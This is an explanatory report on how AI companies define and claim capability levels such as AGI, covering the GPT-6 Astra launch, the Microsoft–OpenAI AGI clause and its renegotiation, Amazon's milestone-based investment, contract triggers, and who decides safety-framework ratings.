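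Morris and colleagues hoped their scale would give researchers and policymakers a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. They rate a system separately on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at one narrow task, while a chatbot that writes passable essays on anything scores far lower on performance and far higher on generality. A company that reported only its model's best result would be hiding how general the model is.

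"Levels of AGI" also separates what a system can do from how much people let it do. Its second list runs from AI as a tool, which a person fully controls, to AI as an agent, which acts by itself. More capable systems make more of these arrangements possible, but the user still chooses among them, and the risks depend on that choice. A very capable model that only answers questions poses different dangers from the same model with access to a bank account. OpenAI's five levels combine capability and autonomy in a single scale that includes both "Reasoners" and "Agents".

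The Google DeepMind scale would make a poor advertisement. In 2023 the company's researchers rated the best general systems, including Google's own chatbot Bard, as Emerging, the lowest grade for any AI, and stressed that no general system had reached a higher one. But the four general grades from Emerging to Exceptional all have AGI in their names. Whatever the scale was designed for, a marketing department could describe an ordinary chatbot as "Emerging AGI" and cite a research paper in support.

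### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a closed briefing for reporters, a promotional video and a long post. Its researchers said the training run was the company's largest, using more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, and the first that earlier models had helped significantly to supervise. OpenAI mainly promoted Astra's ability to use browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs through the screen, much as a person does.

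At the briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival, according to Frederic Lardinois's report in *The New Stack*, which Siegler quotes. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he had once expected a single big moment but now thought AGI had come in bits and pieces, and that he found it reasonable to call Astra the first. He told the reporters that for him personally, "I do think we're there". But he also told the Washington Post that readers could decide for themselves, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era".

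When someone asked Brockman for a formal declaration, he answered neither yes nor no, and pointed out that the term no longer triggered a contract. Until the AGI clause ended in April, welcoming people to AGI could have started a dispute with Microsoft over money and rights. OpenAI's president began doing so five months after that risk had gone, which gives critics a strong example. An innocent explanation is that Astra was much better than the models before it and Brockman meant what he said, and both explanations may be true.

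VentureBeat reported the remark as a stronger claim than OpenAI made in writing. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported the same day that OpenAI isn't officially calling the model AGI. The launch post supports Horne, since it mentions AGI only in the names of the ARC-AGI tests. OpenAI got the headlines, but the claim remained one executive's personal opinion, so nobody can hold the company to it.

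Siegler predicted this on the day, writing that every headline would be that quote. He thinks AGI has become a marketing term, and that Brockman was using it as one. But he also doubted that the line would help OpenAI, because it meant promising that everything will change overnight when many people already resent AI. Gizmodo took the line as the usual hype for a new model, though it found OpenAI unusually excited about this one. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) ran with a link to a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were moving towards stock market listings. A company about to sell shares could use talk of an "AGI era" to attract investors. That gives OpenAI a motive, but doesn't show that Brockman was acting on it.

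### How good the evidence for AGI was

The Charter's definition concerns economically valuable work, so the most relevant evidence would be a test of such work, like OpenAI's own GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) reported that the launch materials left GDPval out. The omission doesn't show how Astra would have scored, and OpenAI did publish results on other professional tasks, such as making spreadsheets and using business software. But if OpenAI had seriously wanted to show that Astra met the Charter's definition, it would presumably have started with GDPval.

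The most quoted score came from ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. OpenAI reports 99.9 per cent for Astra, 7.8 per cent for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The average human tester scores 48 per cent, according to TechRepublic. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said Astra had in effect reached human parity on it and called the result a meaningful step change. OpenAI chose to publish that endorsement, but Kamradt has a strong interest in protecting the test's reputation.

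Astra's lead over other models is less impressive than it looks, because a score depends partly on the software around the model. OpenAI ran Astra with its own software and changed two settings, which it says better match real-world use and do not specifically target this test. Franzen reported that the chip company NVIDIA had scored 100 per cent on the test's public set of 25 environments the month before. According to TechRepublic, it did so by giving Claude Opus 5 extra memory and tools, without which that model scores only about 30 per cent. Much of the gap between 30 per cent and Astra's 99.9 may therefore come from the set-up. Astra's result is still remarkable, but it is weak evidence that AGI arrived with this model.

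OpenAI's post introduces Astra as the world's most intelligent model, but its own table shows Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead on some tests. Astra scores 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra gets 57.2 per cent with tools, against 65.0 for Fable 5.1. Astra leads on most of the other tests in the table. Critics can cite the "most intelligent" claim as marketing, and OpenAI's defenders can reply that a company interested only in advertising would have left out the results where Astra trails.

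Better scores wouldn't settle whether Astra is AGI. An expert quoted by ACS, the Australian Computer Society, did not think Astra had reached AGI on the public evidence, because there was no stable definition to judge it against. She saw this as a problem in the philosophy of science "masquerading as a benchmark problem". A high score shows that a system is good at the test, but someone still has to argue that the test measures general intelligence. By this argument, Brockman's claim can't be judged right or wrong, because nobody had specified what would count as either.

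### What Altman and Nadella had said before

In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that companies claiming an AGI milestone for themselves were engaged in "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". That August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* compares these remarks with the contract the two companies announced that autumn, in which major financial and intellectual property terms depended on OpenAI declaring AGI. The contract was worth billions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the term is meaningless.

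Altman still dislikes the term AGI. He called it "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, according to ACS, and in another interview, reported by Windows Central, he suggested that the AGI milestone might already have passed. He still makes predictions about it, though. On 30 August, the Japanese news site Ledge.ai reported in *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026) that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it could call AGI by the end of the year. Four days later, Brockman thought OpenAI had already reached that point.

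These statements are easier to reconcile than The Decoder suggests. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it used to see AGI as a sudden moment and now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Someone who believes that can consistently find the term "AGI" unhelpful, think AGI is close and disagree with a colleague about whether it has already arrived. Nadella also had a reason to play down the milestone, because Microsoft stood to lose rights when OpenAI reached it. His remark is good evidence that the people who have to pay for a level aren't impressed when a company awards it to itself, but weaker evidence about whether the level means anything.

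### Goals with dates

OpenAI has since moved towards goals with deadlines. It set out to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. This two-step scale is better than the five levels in one respect, because everyone can see whether OpenAI claims to have met a deadline, whereas a level without a date can remain a future goal indefinitely.

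The deadlines lack a definition of what would count as meeting them. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said they would "define what that means" for the 2028 goal when the time came, and preferred this to trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The Decoder objected that Altman had replaced an abstract term with whatever performance goal he chose. The objection is fair, because a company that defines its goal after seeing the results will seldom have to report that it missed.

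When the first deadline came, OpenAI announced in a September 2026 post called *Research acceleration* that it had met the goal. Ledge.ai's August report had already described Astra as working at the level of a research intern. According to an account relayed in the profile quoted in *GPT 6*, Astra could take an idea for an experiment, write it into OpenAI's code, run it and return the results, and could also take a paper and do work that had previously taken a human researcher a week.

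OpenAI gave more detail in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that in October, agents working unaided completed 46 per cent of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A company could call such agents interns, because many human interns fail at half of what they are given and few improve so fast. But another company could decide from the same figures that agents needing help with most two-to-four-hour tasks don't yet qualify.

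The figures are more useful than the title "intern". They come from real tasks and include an unflattering result, and OpenAI can update them next year, so readers can follow the trend and ignore the title. But OpenAI still chooses the tasks and makes the estimates. The median researcher at the company used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and that number is harder to dismiss as publicity. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but staff seldom use that much of a tool that doesn't help them.

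### Whether danger sells

Some critics extend this criticism from scales that carry no duties to safety thresholds, arguing that a warning about a model also promotes it. A company that says its model can break into well-defended computers gives a bank's security team a reason to consider buying it. A danger rating may work better than an ordinary advertisement, because people tend to believe a company that appears to be confessing.

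The Astra launch gives this argument some support, because the information OpenAI published is useful for both safety and sales. In the middle of a post full of customer endorsements, OpenAI states that the model meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, then immediately reports its scores. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a similar test, ExploitGym, it succeeded 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.3 per cent for Sol. During one evaluation, it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

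On 3 September Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and four days later he made the pitch about genius-level employees. The Next Web put the two statements side by side. They are consistent, since a model that can do a skilled programmer's work can also do a skilled hacker's. This overlap makes the critics' argument hard to refute, because nearly any honest account of a general-purpose model's dangers also describes what it can do for a customer.

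If danger ratings are mainly advertising, though, outsiders who check them should find that companies exaggerate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is one test case. In April 2026 Anthropic said the model was a leap in hacking ability and gave it only to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Many companies would like their product to be known as too powerful to sell. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws, which is what defenders most need, was unclear.

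The sceptics were partly right, but they were wrong about exploitation, which mattered most for the restriction because it turns a flaw into an attack. Epoch AI's review had to rely on public evidence, much of it from Anthropic, and it can't show why Anthropic publicised the leap as it did. A true claim can also be good marketing, and Anthropic soon had a product to sell. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months of headlines about Mythos probably helped the launch.

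### The reply that a costly rating is credible

Defenders of the ratings answer that a company loses sales when a rating keeps its product off the market, and wouldn't accept that loss just to compliment its own engineers. Economists call such an action a costly signal. It would be too expensive for someone who was bluffing, so taking it is evidence of sincerity. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era cost nothing, so it isn't evidence of this kind.

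Delaying a release is evidence that a model is dangerous only if the delay costs the company more than the publicity is worth. Suppose a delay costs $300 million in sales, and a reputation for having a dangerously capable model is worth $100 million. A company that exaggerates the danger loses $200 million by delaying. A company whose model really is dangerous also avoids, say, $500 million in expected damage and lawsuits, so it comes out $300 million ahead. Only the second company would choose to delay, so outsiders can learn from its rating. If the reputation is instead worth $400 million, both companies gain from delaying, and outsiders learn nothing from the delay.

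Nobody outside the companies knows those numbers, though the Astra case offers a few hints. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after finding that the model might reach the Critical threshold, as Fried reported, and Altman said it had taken longer than he hoped. The profile quoted in *GPT 6* adds that the company's leaders wouldn't estimate the effect on the launch date, and that even a brief delay could change how much money people expected OpenAI to make, because AI companies are often only weeks ahead of one another. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out, so a delay at that time would be an expensive form of marketing.

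But part of that cost may have had nothing to do with danger. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the limited first release would also give the company time to add computing capacity, because Astra is "a very large model". Forlini also reports that the delay had no specified length and was meant partly to ensure a smooth launch. If OpenAI needed some of those weeks anyway, the safety rating cost it less than it seems, and a sceptic can fairly give the signal less weight. The restrictions that remained after launch are a more credible signal. Astra refuses to write working demonstrations of attacks, which some security firms would pay for, and OpenAI warned ordinary customers that its extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

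## The case for writing levels into contracts

Writing a capability level into a contract gives someone outside the company a reason to dispute the company's claims. Customers lose very little if OpenAI calls a model an "innovator" too soon, but an investor whose rights end when a model is called AGI will want proof and can go to court over it. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft contained a clause of this kind for almost seven years, and its 2026 agreement with Amazon may have contained another.

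### Why both sides might want an AGI clause

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to build AGI for the benefit of humanity, but it soon needed more money than donations could supply. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts that in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and gave Microsoft access to its technology in return for $1 billion and computing infrastructure. An ordinary licence might have covered everything OpenAI built during its term, including AGI. The AGI clause excluded AGI from the deal, so OpenAI could raise money from its early systems without selling the technology it was founded to build.

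OpenAI's best argument for the clause is that it let the non-profit board keep control of AGI. That board had a duty to the company's mission, while Microsoft's directors answer to its shareholders. If AGI turned out to be as powerful as OpenAI expected, whoever held the commercial rights would influence who could use it, how quickly it spread and which precautions came first. A board that had already sold exclusive rights could not easily hold the system back or share it widely. The board also had to reserve this power early, because nobody would give up a claim to AGI once it existed. In 2019 AGI seemed remote, so giving up that claim was probably an easy concession for Microsoft, according to Reuters.

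The columnist Matt Levine imagined the clause working as intended in a 2023 joke that Willison quotes. In the joke, OpenAI's board pays the investors their capped return and goes back to running the company for humanity, and the investors have no legal recourse because they agreed to those terms. The joke also shows the weakness of OpenAI's argument, which is that declaring AGI to protect humanity would also save the company a great deal of money, so outsiders would struggle to tell which motive had led the board to do it.

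The clause lets OpenAI and Microsoft make a deal without agreeing on how likely AGI is during the licence. Suppose the rights to AGI would be worth $100 billion, and OpenAI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in that time, while Microsoft thinks the chance is 5 per cent. OpenAI would want about $50 billion extra to include AGI, but Microsoft would pay only $5 billion. If they leave AGI out, Microsoft gives up rights that it values far less than OpenAI does, and they can bargain over ordinary products, where their estimates are much closer. As with if-then commitments, though, they still have to agree on how to recognize AGI.

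An investor can also promise a large sum, pay part of it at once, and pay the rest only when the company reaches a given capability level. This protects the investor from paying in advance for progress that never comes. In both arrangements, though, the company gains by announcing that it has reached the level and the investor bears the cost, so the investor should care a lot about who makes the announcement.

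### The 2019 licence and the $100 billion test

When OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft in July 2019, it wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Its Charter had defined AGI a year earlier but included no test for it. OpenAI later wrote, in a public description of its structure, that its licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft excluded AGI and that its non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, which left the seller to decide when the sale would stop.

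The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" can be read in two ways. Willison describes a clause under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become void. But a licence for pre-AGI technology could also mean that Microsoft keeps the older models and gets no rights to AGI. The difference matters because Microsoft built Copilot, its AI assistant, on OpenAI's models. Copilot would fall behind its competitors if Microsoft kept only the older models, but if Microsoft lost all its rights, it would have to find another model to run Copilot.

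A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. *The Information* described the test in December 2024 from documents OpenAI had given to investors. Willison takes the details from TechCrunch's summary of that article, so the public knows the test only at third hand.

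Microsoft had good reason to want the profit test. Under a loose definition of AGI, OpenAI's board could have declared AGI after an impressive research demonstration and ended Microsoft's rights before its investment had paid off. The test tied the loss of those rights to the point where OpenAI's technology could pay its early investors in full. In effect, it worked more like a limit on Microsoft's return than a judgment about intelligence.

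But an auditor can count only the profits a company has earned, while "the ability to generate" profits has to be forecast. OpenAI could have argued that a new system would earn $100 billion over the next decade, and Microsoft could have replied that nobody knew what customers would pay. Still, the looser wording is sensible because a dangerous system that OpenAI's board kept off the market would earn nothing. A test of earned profits would leave that system within Microsoft's licence, which the clause was supposed to prevent.

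### The expert panel of October 2025

By late 2025 Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI. On 28 October the two companies announced a new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) described in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft would hold a stake of roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion, in OpenAI's reorganized for-profit company. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

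The agreement divided Microsoft's rights into those that AGI would end and those that would survive it.

| Right or duty | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and exclusive sale of its programming interface through Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft held both | Exclusivity ended |
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Licensed through 2032 | Still licensed through 2032, including post-AGI models, with "appropriate safety guardrails" |
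| Confidential research methods, and models meant only for research or internal use | Microsoft had rights through 2030 at the latest | Rights ended |
| Model architecture and weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and data-centre technology | Microsoft had rights | Rights survived |
| OpenAI's payment of a share of its revenue | Continued | Ended, though OpenAI could take longer to pay what it owed |
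| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | Applied | Ended |
| Microsoft's 27 per cent stake | Microsoft kept it | Microsoft kept it |

A few terms did not depend on AGI. Microsoft lost any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware and gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, so Microsoft would keep earning a lot from OpenAI as a supplier whatever the panel decided.

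By 2025, OpenAI had given up much of the control that had justified the clause. The 2019 wording excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, but under the 2025 terms Microsoft would receive post-AGI models for years, and the guardrails were the main concession to safety. The most obvious consequence of declaring AGI was now financial, although the board could still withhold OpenAI's research methods and any model it kept for internal use, which might include its most powerful systems.

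Microsoft no longer had to trust OpenAI's judgment alone. But OpenAI published very little about the panel, and its announcement omitted who the members were, who would appoint them, what tests they would use, what evidence OpenAI would have to show them and how long they could take. The timing was also partly unclear. The revenue share and the research rights depended on the panel's verification, the computing limits applied until somebody declared AGI, and Microsoft's exclusivity lasted "until" AGI. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had spent a year deciding, the companies would have needed the full contract to know which terms applied in the meantime.

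The definition the panel would apply was also secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the panel would have used the Charter's wording, the $100 billion test or something else. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

The contract did separate loose talk from a formal claim. According to Reuters, Altman said on a podcast late in 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Microsoft kept receiving its 20 per cent share of OpenAI's revenue after that remark, whereas a formal declaration to a panel could have ended it.

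### How the clause ended

Between the February statement and the April amendment, Reuters thought a contractual dispute was almost inevitable because the agreement was opaque and the sums were huge. The companies renegotiated instead. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", with a cap on the total. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share.

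The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) both took the phrase about technology progress to refer to the AGI clause. Brockman's September remark about contractual triggers makes this reading fairly safe.

### What a declaration was worth

The share was reportedly about 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI earned $50 billion in 2027, $75 billion in 2028, $100 billion in 2029 and $125 billion in 2030. It would owe Microsoft $10 billion, $15 billion, $20 billion and $25 billion in those years, or $70 billion altogether.

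Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have saved the whole $70 billion if the panel had verified its declaration at the end of 2026. It would have saved $60 billion with verification at the end of 2027, $45 billion at the end of 2028, and $25 billion at the end of 2029. OpenAI therefore gained by declaring early, while Microsoft gained from delay. Each year of delay cost OpenAI more than the one before because its revenue was growing.

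Microsoft's loss would have been smaller than OpenAI's saving, because Microsoft owned 27 per cent of OpenAI. If each dollar saved added a dollar to OpenAI's value, a $70 billion saving would raise the value of Microsoft's stake by about $19 billion. Microsoft's net loss would be about $51 billion, and OpenAI's other owners would gain the same amount. This estimate leaves out taxes, any change in Microsoft's stake and any payments due after 2030.

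The 2019 terms are harder to price because a declaration could also have ended Microsoft's access to new models. Assume that OpenAI already owed Microsoft a 20 per cent revenue share under those terms and that a declaration ended it. Assume also that Microsoft made a profit of $10 billion a year from products that needed OpenAI's newest models, and that half of this profit would move to OpenAI if Microsoft lost the licence. Beyond the effect of ending the revenue share, Microsoft would lose $40 billion over four years and OpenAI would gain $20 billion.

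| Terms in force | Gain to OpenAI from AGI at the end of 2026 | Cost to Microsoft | Who gained from an early declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 licence, with the assumptions above | $90 billion | $110 billion | OpenAI |
| October 2025 agreement | $70 billion, plus the value of ending exclusivity and keeping its research secret | $70 billion, or about $51 billion after counting its stake, plus the loss of exclusivity and research rights | OpenAI |
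| April 2026 amendment | Nothing from the revenue share | Nothing from the revenue share | Neither company |

The 2023 profit test would have changed when OpenAI could claim AGI. If a quarter of OpenAI's assumed revenue were profit, its profits from 2027 would total $87.5 billion by the end of 2030 and pass $100 billion during 2031. A strict test of earned profits would have protected all payments to Microsoft through 2030. On the looser reading, OpenAI could have claimed AGI as soon as it forecast $100 billion in profits, and the whole $70 billion might have depended on whether that forecast was convincing.

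Similar arithmetic suggests why both companies might have preferred the April 2026 terms. The real cap is secret, so suppose it was $50 billion, and that Microsoft expected the panel either to verify AGI at the end of 2027 or not to do so before 2031. If Microsoft put the chance of verification at 40 per cent, the old terms were worth 0.4 × $10 billion + 0.6 × $70 billion, or $46 billion, which is less than a guaranteed $50 billion. If it put the chance at only 20 per cent, the old terms were worth $58 billion and it should have kept them. The two deals are worth the same when the chance is one in three.

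On money alone, OpenAI's calculation was the reverse. It should have accepted the $50 billion cap only if it thought the chance of verification was below one in three, which would be surprising for the company that talked most about AGI. OpenAI probably wanted other things from the deal too. It wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public has good reason to remove a dispute over a fifth of its revenue. OpenAI cited "flexibility" and "certainty" among its reasons for the amendment. This suggests the AGI clause was useful to OpenAI as a bargaining chip, even though OpenAI never formally invoked it.

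### Amazon's $35 billion milestone

Two months before the clause ended, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 27 February, it would pay $15 billion on 31 March. It could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but had to buy them all, subject to certain conditions, if OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. This commitment would expire at the end of 2028.

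Under the contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the milestone would have triggered payment quickly. OpenAI had two business days to notify Amazon of a "Mandatory Funding Event", and Amazon then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. A listing allowed more time, with payment due four weeks after OpenAI gave notice of the listing or five business days after it publicly filed its registration document, whichever was later. If either company refused to perform, the other could ask a Delaware court to compel it.

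Amazon blacked out the definition of the Mandatory Funding Event and the "Specified Events" that could delay its obligation to pay. The filing carries the usual notice that the omitted information is "not material", but shareholders could not see what event might oblige Amazon to spend $35 billion within about a week. Outsiders also can't tell who would have judged whether the event had happened. The visible text makes OpenAI responsible for reporting it, and any provision for an outside judge would be in the hidden definition.

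Journalists tried to supply the missing details. *The Information* reported in February that Amazon's money could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) referred more cautiously to a "technological milestone". GeekWire, which reviewed the filings when they appeared, treated the AGI link as speculation by The Verge and others.

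Altman told CNBC on the day of the announcement that OpenAI was not "doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". That describes Microsoft's rights, which were to end at AGI. The reported Amazon milestone would instead have released a payment at AGI, so his remark doesn't contradict the report, although GeekWire took it as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. The filing doesn't show whether the hidden milestone was AGI, and Altman hasn't confirmed or denied that it was.

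Amazon then paid the remaining $35 billion early. In its first-quarter report, Amazon (2026) recorded the initial $15 billion as paid and the $35 billion as outstanding. It disclosed the later payments in its next quarterly report, on 31 July. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* gives the amounts from that filing as $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after 30 June, and the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* gives the same figures. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

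The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had met neither condition, according to 张's summary on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. The contract's terms fit this account. A Mandatory Funding Event would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, but it could voluntarily buy any amount. The split between the two periods therefore suggests that at least the $13.7 billion was voluntary. This isn't conclusive, because the contract also allowed a partial purchase when the law prevented Amazon from buying everything.

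Amazon had commercial reasons not to wait. In February, it announced that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $100 billion of its cloud services over eight years. OpenAI would also use about two gigawatts of capacity from Amazon's Trainium chips. According to sources cited in the *Financial Times* report, Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over whether the Amazon partnership broke that contract. That dispute was about cloud services, where the parties could see what OpenAI was doing, while the much vaguer AGI clause never reached a court.

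Amazon's early payment also made the hidden milestone irrelevant, because the contract ended once Amazon had bought all the shares. Even if the milestone was AGI, no Amazon money depended on it by September, when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

### What makes a trigger workable

Other industries have had longer to learn how to write triggers. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, which insurers and other companies use to pass on the risk of a hurricane, flood or pandemic. Investors receive regular payments for taking the risk and lose money if the disaster happens. Some early contracts were unclear, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what theirs covered. The market has since moved towards triggers that both sides can observe and neither can change, such as the wind speed at a particular place.

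Drug companies solve a related problem when they buy smaller firms with experimental medicines. The buyer and seller often disagree about what an unproven drug is worth, so the buyer promises an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it by a certain date. The seller can influence the quality of the application, but the FDA decides whether to approve the drug and receives none of the payment.

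A workable trigger should be observable, hard for either party to manipulate, and possible for a third party to judge. It should also track what the parties care about. A wind gauge can record a violent storm that causes little damage, or miss one that destroys a town just outside its range. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk, and they often accept some of it in exchange for fewer disputes. The four triggers in OpenAI's contracts show the same trade-off.

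| Trigger | Observable? | Hard to manipulate? | Third-party judge? | Tracks AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter definition, with OpenAI's board deciding | No: it has no test for "most" valuable work | No: OpenAI gains from its own decision | No | Yes, in principle |
| $100 billion profit test | Yes for earned profits, no for the "ability" to earn them | Partly: OpenAI controls its prices, spending and forecasts | None reported, though auditors could check earned profits | Weakly |
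| Independent expert panel | Unclear: the companies published no test | Partly: OpenAI chose when to declare but needed the panel to agree | Yes | Probably, depending on the secret definition |
| Stock market listing | Yes | Partly: OpenAI chooses the date but needs regulators and buyers | Yes | No |

The listing is the most practical of these triggers. Anyone can look up whether a company's shares trade on an exchange. OpenAI could list earlier to get Amazon's money, but it would have to publish its accounts and find buyers for its shares. However, a listing doesn't measure AI capability, since a company can go public with mediocre models or stay private after building AGI.

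The Charter definition, by contrast, concerns the right event, but each party could choose its own meaning of "most" and neither could prove the other wrong. The profit test is better for an investor that mainly wants its money back. It poorly serves a board that wants to keep dangerous technology out of commercial hands, because a system could be dangerous long before anyone could show that it would earn $100 billion.

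The expert panel came closest to the FDA model, because people outside both companies would have judged the capability itself. But an FDA applicant knows who will decide, and the FDA has published procedures and long experience of judging trials. OpenAI and Microsoft would have needed to settle the tests before either knew the results, choose panel members with no stake in the outcome, give them full access to the system and set a deadline for the decision. The companies may have done some of this in private. If they didn't, the panel would have had to define AGI while deciding whether it had been achieved, with perhaps $70 billion depending on the answer.

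Better drafting could have fixed the procedure, but AGI would still have been hard to test for. FDA approval works as a trigger partly because a drug treats a specific disease, and a trial can compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. AGI covers a huge range of tasks, and a system may be far better than people at some and worse at others. A contract could instead name narrower abilities, such as completing a fixed set of week-long engineering projects at a stated success rate. An independent tester could check that, but a company could also train its model for those specific projects, and the investor might end up paying for a model that does well on the test but not on other engineering work.

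In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft chose simpler triggers for ending the revenue share: the year 2030 and a cap on total payments.

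## Who decides that a level has been reached

Only OpenAI's contract with Microsoft required outsiders, in the form of an expert panel, to confirm that a company had reached a level, and OpenAI never submitted a declaration to the panel. Under the safety frameworks, each company decides how dangerous its own models are. Outsiders reviewed several of those decisions in 2026, sometimes in great detail, but a company could keep its rating regardless of what the reviewers found.

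### The decision inside each company

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sends recommendations to the leadership, which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. A member who annoyed the leadership by repeatedly objecting to launches would depend on the same leadership to be reappointed.

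Only the board can overrule the chief executive, by reversing a decision or ordering a different course "where necessary". Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the framework doesn't require the committee's consent before a launch, so the board could review a model only after customers are using it.

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. After the decision, Anthropic informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors.

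A Risk Report needs approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger from competitors' models. The board must also approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. Unlike OpenAI's board, neither has an express power to reverse an ordinary decision. Anthropic's board could presumably replace the chief executive over a dispute about test results, but that would be a drastic step.

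At Google DeepMind, release ordinarily depends on an internal review body accepting the safety case. On paper, that makes the body stronger than OpenAI's advisory group, which can only make recommendations. But it is unclear whether Google's senior executives could override the review body.

Employees provide another check. Anthropic shows the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, and OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of a model's results and the advisory group's recommendation. Employees who work with the models may spot a weak argument that a director would miss. They can report a suspected breach of the policy but have no vote on the rating.

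### Showing a capability and ruling it out

The evidence about a model is often mixed, so the decision can depend on the standard of proof. Under one standard, a model reaches a level once testers show that it has the capability. Under the other, the company treats the model as having reached the level until testers rule the capability out. Both standards give the same result for very weak and very strong models, but they give different results when testers can neither show the capability nor rule it out.

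Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. It runs a test that a capable model would pass 80 per cent of the time and an incapable one 5 per cent of the time. A pass would raise the chance to about 87 per cent, and a failure would lower it to about 8 per cent. Neither result would be enough for a company that wants 90 per cent confidence before declaring the level reached and a chance below 5 per cent before ruling it out.

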